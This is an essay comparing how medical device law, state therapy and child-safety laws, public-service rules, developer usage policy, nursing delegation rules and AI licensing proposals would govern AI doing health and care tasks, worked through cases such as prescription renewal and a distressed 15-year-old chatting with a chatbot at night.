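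- Severity: how much harm an error would do, and whether anyone could undo it. The international grid for medical software and Europe's Rule 11 both sort products this way.
- Urgency: how soon someone has to act. FDA does not exempt software for decisions that leave a doctor no time to check.
- Judgement: whether a fixed rule settles the answer. The EU AI Act can exempt narrow procedural tasks, and Anthropic lets Claude mark a multiple-choice exam without review but not an essay exam that decides who graduates.
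- Relationship: whether the AI acts as a companion over time. New York's and California's laws on children depend mainly on this.
- Scope: whether the tool can do only one thing. New York exempts some chatbots that cannot respond on other topics.
- Access to a human: whether the person can reach someone. Colorado requires the therapist to take part live, and England's standards require school products to alert staff to a pupil in distress.

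Each framework has gaps where it lacks one of these criteria. Device law has no test for relationships, so a program that recommends an antibiotic to a patient may need FDA review while a chatbot that becomes her closest friend does not. New York's law makes little distinction by severity. A chatbot may violate it by telling a child "I'm proud of you" or by telling her to hide her self-harm, and the maximum penalty is the same. Illinois reserves both comfort after a bad day and treatment of a severe illness to licensed professionals, because its definition of therapeutic communication does not depend on how ill the client is.

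Urgency can also count for or against using AI. It is a reason for the FDA to regulate a doctor's software more strictly, but when someone alone at night tells a chatbot about an overdose, it would make no sense to hold the reply until a professional approves it.

### Six tasks under five frameworks

In the table, "device law" means the FDA's rules, "therapy law" means the Illinois Act, and "child safety law" means New York's and California's laws. The public-service column draws on the EU AI Act, England's standards for school products and councils' own policies. The last column follows Anthropic's usage policy. "Review first" means that a qualified person must review the output before anyone relies on it.

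| Task | Device law | Therapy law | Child safety law | Public-service rules | Developer policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking an appointment | Offering slots: no rule. Judging urgency: probably a device | Scheduling: allowed. Judging a client's urgency: probably reserved | No rule for a tool that only books | Offering slots: not high-risk. Emergency triage: high-risk | Offering slots: allowed. Ranking a waiting list: review first |
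| Explaining maths to a 12-year-old | No rule | No rule | Hints and solutions both allowed, with limits on tone and memory | Hints first, full solution after a genuine attempt | Allowed, with safeguards for minors |
| Taking a history | Suggesting a cause to a doctor: may be exempt. To the patient: a device | Therapy intake: questionnaire unclear, exploring feelings reserved | California: a companion chatbot may not diagnose a child unless it is a regulated device | High-risk if used for emergency triage | Asking questions: allowed. Diagnosing: review first |
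| Renewing a blood-pressure prescription | Unsettled: a device, or the practice of medicine | No rule | No rule for adults | No rule specific to prescribing | Review first |
| Talking at night with a distressed 15-year-old | General chatbot: outside in practice. Treating depression: a device | A therapist may not delegate it. General chatbots: unclear | A kind reply: allowed. Months of friendship: restricted | A school product must alert staff | Comfort: allowed, with safeguards for minors. Treatment: review first |
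| Drafting a social worker's note | No rule | Therapy notes: allowed, with consent for recorded sessions | No rule, because no child uses the tool | Many councils allow it if the social worker checks. Probably not high-risk | Usually exempt as internal drafting |

The frameworks agree most about the simplest version of each task. None of them prohibits software from offering available appointments, and those that cover medical advice distinguish between explaining how a drug works and telling a patient to take it.

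The frameworks also largely agree that AI may draft the social worker's note, but this agreement is less reassuring because a court may later rely on the note to decide where a child lives. The note is still among the least regulated tasks in the table. It looks harmless on most of the criteria because a professional receives it, nothing is urgent and no relationship forms. Only the severity of the possible harm suggests a higher risk, and a framework that classifies the tool by its immediate purpose will not account for it.

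### Renewing the prescription

The frameworks disagree about renewing the blood-pressure prescription. Utah has agreed in principle that an AI may renew it before any doctor looks at the case. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that a licensed practitioner was still authorising every request in November. When that changes, a service running on Claude would appear to break Anthropic's review rule, even with the state's permission.

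Utah gives most weight to severity and scope, since renewing a prescription only continues a drug that a doctor chose. Anthropic's rule depends on the subject and the recipient, and is just as strict for routine tasks. Each approach suits the body that uses it, because Utah signs an agreement with one company and receives its data, whereas Anthropic has many customers and can apply a uniform rule more easily.

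Neither approach settles how accurate the AI has to be. Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, asked at a *Newsweek* event whether 95% accuracy would be good enough for software that detects sepsis, or 80%, or 70%. He answered, "we don't know." States may well choose different figures. According to Tanner, the consultancy Manatt Health counted more than 280 health care AI bills in state legislatures in the first half of 2026, and 33 had become law in 22 states by the end of July.

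### Talking at night

The frameworks classify the case of the distressed 15-year-old differently because they regulate different parts of the conversation. Device law and several therapy laws depend heavily on what the product claims to do. Illinois also restricts who may conduct therapy, and New York restricts how the chatbot presents itself and what it remembers.

Each of these rules has a sensible purpose, but nobody designed them to work together, and in combination they can favour the less tested product. A general chatbot that discloses it is a machine, makes no claim to treat anyone and stores nothing from past conversations could talk to a depressed teenager every night with few legal problems. A specialised program for depressed teenagers might have a clinical trial behind it and keep a record of which exercise she found hard last week. Illinois would probably bar that program unless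 a licensed professional conducted the therapy, and New York's memory rule would appear to stop it from using last week's conversation.

### What nurses may delegate

Professions already have rules for passing tasks to someone without the same licence. ANA and NCSBN's *National Guidelines for Nursing Delegation* (2019), a joint statement from the American Nurses Association and the council of state nursing boards, tells nurses to check five "rights" before they delegate to, for example, a nursing assistant:

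- Right task: it is in the assistant's job description or the workplace's written policies.
- Right circumstance: the patient is stable. If that changes, the assistant tells the nurse, who reconsiders.
- Right person: the assistant has shown that she can do the task.
- Right directions and communication: the nurse gives instructions for this particular patient, and the assistant changes nothing without asking.
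- Right supervision and evaluation: the nurse monitors the work, stays available and follows up with the patient.

A nurse may never delegate clinical reasoning, nursing judgement or critical decisions. The nurse remains accountable for the patient, while the assistant is responsible for carrying out the task correctly.

Under these rules, a nurse could delegate some history-taking to an AI, but not all of it. The AI could give a stable patient a fixed questionnaire before a routine visit if a nurse chose the questions and read the answers. If the patient mentioned chest pain, the AI would have to alert the nurse. An AI that chose its own follow-up questions and suggested a cause would be exercising clinical reasoning, which the nurse could not delegate. FDA's exemption, by contrast, can cover software that suggests a cause, provided a professional reads the suggestion and can check the basis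 for it.

The comparison fails partly because an AI and an assistant have different strengths. An assistant usually has less medical training than the nurse but can see that a patient is pale and sweating. A text chatbot cannot see the patient, although it may reason well about what the patient types. In Google's symptom study, a model that chose its own questions did not do significantly worse than one that followed a standard list. A ban on delegating judgement might therefore exclude something AI does well while still allowing tasks that depend on noticing how the patient looks.

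ANA and NCSBN also rely on the assistant to refuse work she does not feel ready for, and on the nurse to decide case by case whether to delegate. But a hospital normally switches software on for every patient at once. If no clinician who knows the patient has decided to involve the AI, nobody has delegated anything. The situation is closer to a handoff, in which one licensed professional transfers responsibility to another, except that the AI has no licence.

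### Licensing AI as a practitioner

*Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) argues that device rules written for narrow tools no longer fit AI that can do many medical tasks. It is unclear which company should answer to the regulator when one builds the underlying model, another adapts it and a third adds features.

*U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, from Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, compares a plan for licensing AI with how clinicians qualify. The AI would have to pass technical tests for each skill and then work under supervision in accredited centres, much like a junior doctor. Its licence would specify which functions it may perform, for which patients and how independently. Each hospital could grant it narrower privileges or switch it off. It would retake updated tests every year,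 and a board could demand changes, put it on probation or revoke its licence.

The supervising clinician and the institution would be liable for higher-risk functions or work under a restricted licence. Developers would become liable as the AI gained autonomy in lower-risk work. Utah has so far relaxed the named doctor's professional duties without assigning them as clearly to anyone else.

Alon Bergman co-wrote a related proposal, published in *JAMA* in April 2026, and explains it in an interview for Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent*. The AI would have to score at or above the human median on all three parts of the American medical licensing exam, then treat a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed the cases. Bergman wants Congress to create a federal office to certify such systems, and states to accept its certificates.

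In Bergman's example, a newly licensed AI might take histories and recommend next steps in a rural clinic but could not prescribe without a clinician, so the blood-pressure renewal would remain support use. Other proposals would let AI act directly. Bressman and colleagues note that the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress, would let AI prescribe without a human's approval.

The Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would let a company's AI renew the prescription alone under a licence for the highest level of autonomy. Like the international grid for medical software, the bill considers both how serious the condition is and what part the AI plays. But it lacks the grid's note about lay users, and its August version requires no licence for AI that only advises a patient about a chronic illness. Suggesting a higher dose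 to a man with high blood pressure might therefore need no licence, while renewing his existing dose without supervision would need one at the highest level.

The Cicero Institute argues that patients will use AI whatever legislatures do, that shortages of doctors already harm people, and that a licensed company with malpractice cover is safer than an unregulated app. The insurance requirement would give an injured patient someone to claim from. The speed of licensing is harder to defend. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) explains that under the September version, a company would automatically receive a provisional licence on its own sworn statement if the state did not decide within 90 days. Any rule materially restricting what AI providers may do would need a two-thirds vote of an advisory board. Legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced earlier versions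 in 2026, and neither passed.

Nonalgorithmic also objects that a doctor's licence is held by a person whom a board can question and discipline. The model bill would instead license a company, let software make the decision, and protect the doctor named as medical director from automatic liability for that decision.

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of American doctors, prefers to authorise particular functions. Vaidya (2026), in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*, reports that its October framework addresses which tasks an AI may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable. In November it adopted a policy against licensing AI as a physician, according to the AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* Its members have an obvious interest in that policy, as AI companies have in the model bill. For the renewal itself, the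 AMA's approach could still have the same result as Bergman's, with an AI authorised for one function once the evidence supports it.

A deeper disagreement is over whether supervision should be permanent. Ezekiel Emanuel, one of Bergman's co-authors, expects human oversight to make results worse as models become more accurate (Southwick, 2026, *Ezekiel Emanuel*). The consumer group Public Citizen wants state medical boards to stop AI from practising medicine independently, arguing that software takes on no professional ethical duties. Trials could test Emanuel's prediction but could not answer Public Citizen's objection.

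The comparison with a doctor's licence fails in practice. An exam is useful for judging doctors because someone who passes it can usually also hold a conversation and notice when a patient is confused. The Oxford study found that an AI's good test answers do not guarantee good decisions by the people who use it. Bergman's supervised period would reveal some of these failures if it measured what patients did after the consultation.

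The other difference is scale. A faulty model can repeat one mistake in every clinic that uses it, while a careless doctor harms only her own patients. Suspending the model's licence would close the service in all those clinics on the same day, so a regulator might hesitate, especially if rural clinics have no replacement.

### Rules for research with children

Licensing proposals say little about children, but medical researchers have long had to decide what risks a child may take. The Code of Federal Regulations (2017) sets the American rules for research that the Department of Health and Human Services conducts or funds. An ethics committee sorts each study by its risks and benefits.

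A study with no more than minimal risk can go ahead if the researchers arrange to obtain a parent's permission and the child's assent, which means she actively agrees and doesn't merely fail to object. Risk is minimal if the likely harm or discomfort is no greater than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or routine examinations. If the risk is higher but the study may benefit the child directly, the committee must also find that the benefit justifies the risk and that the balance between them is at least as good as in the alternatives. The limits are much tighter for riskier studies that offer the child no direct benefit.

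If a study had distressed 15-year-olds talk to a chatbot every night for three months, a committee would probably put it above minimal risk, because the chatbot could miss suicidal thoughts or make a lonely teenager more dependent. The committee might approve the study if the chatbot offered a credible treatment and staff read the messages, as they did in the Therabot trial. It would also compare the chatbot with alternatives such as a school counsellor. Approval would be much harder to get for a chatbot meant only to keep teenagers company, because its makers would have to show a prospect of direct benefit.

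This test is stricter than any in the child safety laws, but it is hard to apply to products. A study has a written plan, a committee and an end date, while a company can usually release the same chatbot to the public without a committee's approval, and users may keep talking to it for years.

The definition of minimal risk is also awkward here because it measures risk against daily life. Some young Americans already ask generative AI for advice when they are upset. If a committee treated that as an ordinary part of growing up, the product would look low-risk simply because it was popular.

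Requiring parental permission is also difficult, since a teenager may be writing to a chatbot because she cannot talk to her parents. The rules let a committee waive permission where it would not reasonably protect the children, such as those who have been abused or neglected, if the researchers substitute another safeguard. A committee can consider this in advance for a whole study, but a company that wants to alert a parent under California's law has to judge the danger for each child separately.

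### Which tasks do people want to keep human?

Ethics committees and licensing boards weigh benefits against risks, so better results could change their decisions. But some people object to AI doing certain work however well it performs. *Performance or Principle* (Friis and Riley, 2025) surveyed 2,357 Americans about 940 occupations. Respondents supported automating 30% of occupations with the AI available at the time, and 58% if AI could outperform humans at lower cost. But they found automation morally repugnant in 12% of occupations, including caregiving, therapy and spiritual leadership.

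The results suggest that most resistance would fade if AI were shown to perform well, but that better trial results would not end the disagreement about care and therapy. They also give some support to the Illinois Act, which reserves comfort and empathy for licensed people regardless of how well software performs.

The survey asked about whole occupations, but most rules concern tasks. Someone who finds an AI nanny repugnant may not mind software that plans the week's meals. Carers in England judged the use of AI in a social care assessment much less harshly if a social worker had checked its summary. Many people may want a human to remain in the caring role but accept AI doing some of the work.

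Opinions about an imagined service can also differ from what people do when they need help. In a Pew Research Center survey from December 2022, 79% of American adults said they would not want to use an AI chatbot if they were seeking mental health support. ChatGPT was only a few weeks old, so few respondents must have tried such a chatbot. Few were probably on a waiting list for therapy, and those who were might have answered differently.

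Public disapproval is a weak reason to stop an adult from using a chatbot she finds helpful, because she can judge for herself and others do not have to use it. It is a stronger reason for young children, because adults choose their carers anyway. For a 15-year-old, its weight is somewhere in between.

### The 15-year-old, one criterion at a time

Suppose a 15-year-old tells a general-purpose chatbot at one in the morning that her friends have stopped speaking to her. She has written to it most nights for two months.

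The recipient reads each reply before any adult does, so this is clearly direct action. Whether that is acceptable is a question of values, because she may be honest only because the exchange is private. If a counsellor read every message, some bad replies would be less likely to do harm, but the recipient might stop writing.

Judging severity requires knowing how often such conversations make teenagers worse, and that information is missing. Even with a precise figure, people could disagree about whether to offer the chatbot if, for example, it gave 1,000 teenagers mild relief and led one to delay getting help for suicidal thoughts.

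Urgency depends on whether she is in danger tonight. That is a factual question, but the chatbot may misjudge it, especially if the signs build up over many messages. A company can make its system more sensitive, but that will also alarm more families whose children were never at risk, so someone has to decide how many false alarms to accept for each real one.

Only part of the conversation requires judgement. A fixed rule can supply the crisis line's number, and engineers can test whether it appears when it should. But whether she should apologise to her friends or find new ones is a question no rule settles. Researchers could compare the chatbot's advice with a counsellor's, but no experiment could show whether advice about friendship ought to come from someone who has had friends. People who believe it should will not change their minds because the chatbot scored well.

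Researchers could find out in a school year whether she sees her friends less as she writes more, or whether the conversations help her go back to them. If she withdraws, there is a good case for limits on memory and time. Even if she doesn't, some parents will object to their daughter confiding most in a company's product.

How a chatbot's scope affects its safety is almost entirely a factual question. Restricting the chatbot to homework would help only if it still recognised when a user was in distress, and selling it as a therapy tool would not by itself make it safe.

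Finally, someone needs to find out which people she could reach at that hour and whether she would contact them. A crisis line may be open, but she may think her problem is too small for it. Her mother is asleep in the next room, but the chatbot has no information about whether she would comfort her daughter or punish her. If the girl's life is in imminent danger, most people would accept waking her mother unless that would increase the danger. On an ordinary bad night, whether to tell a parent depends on how much privacy a 15-year-old should have.
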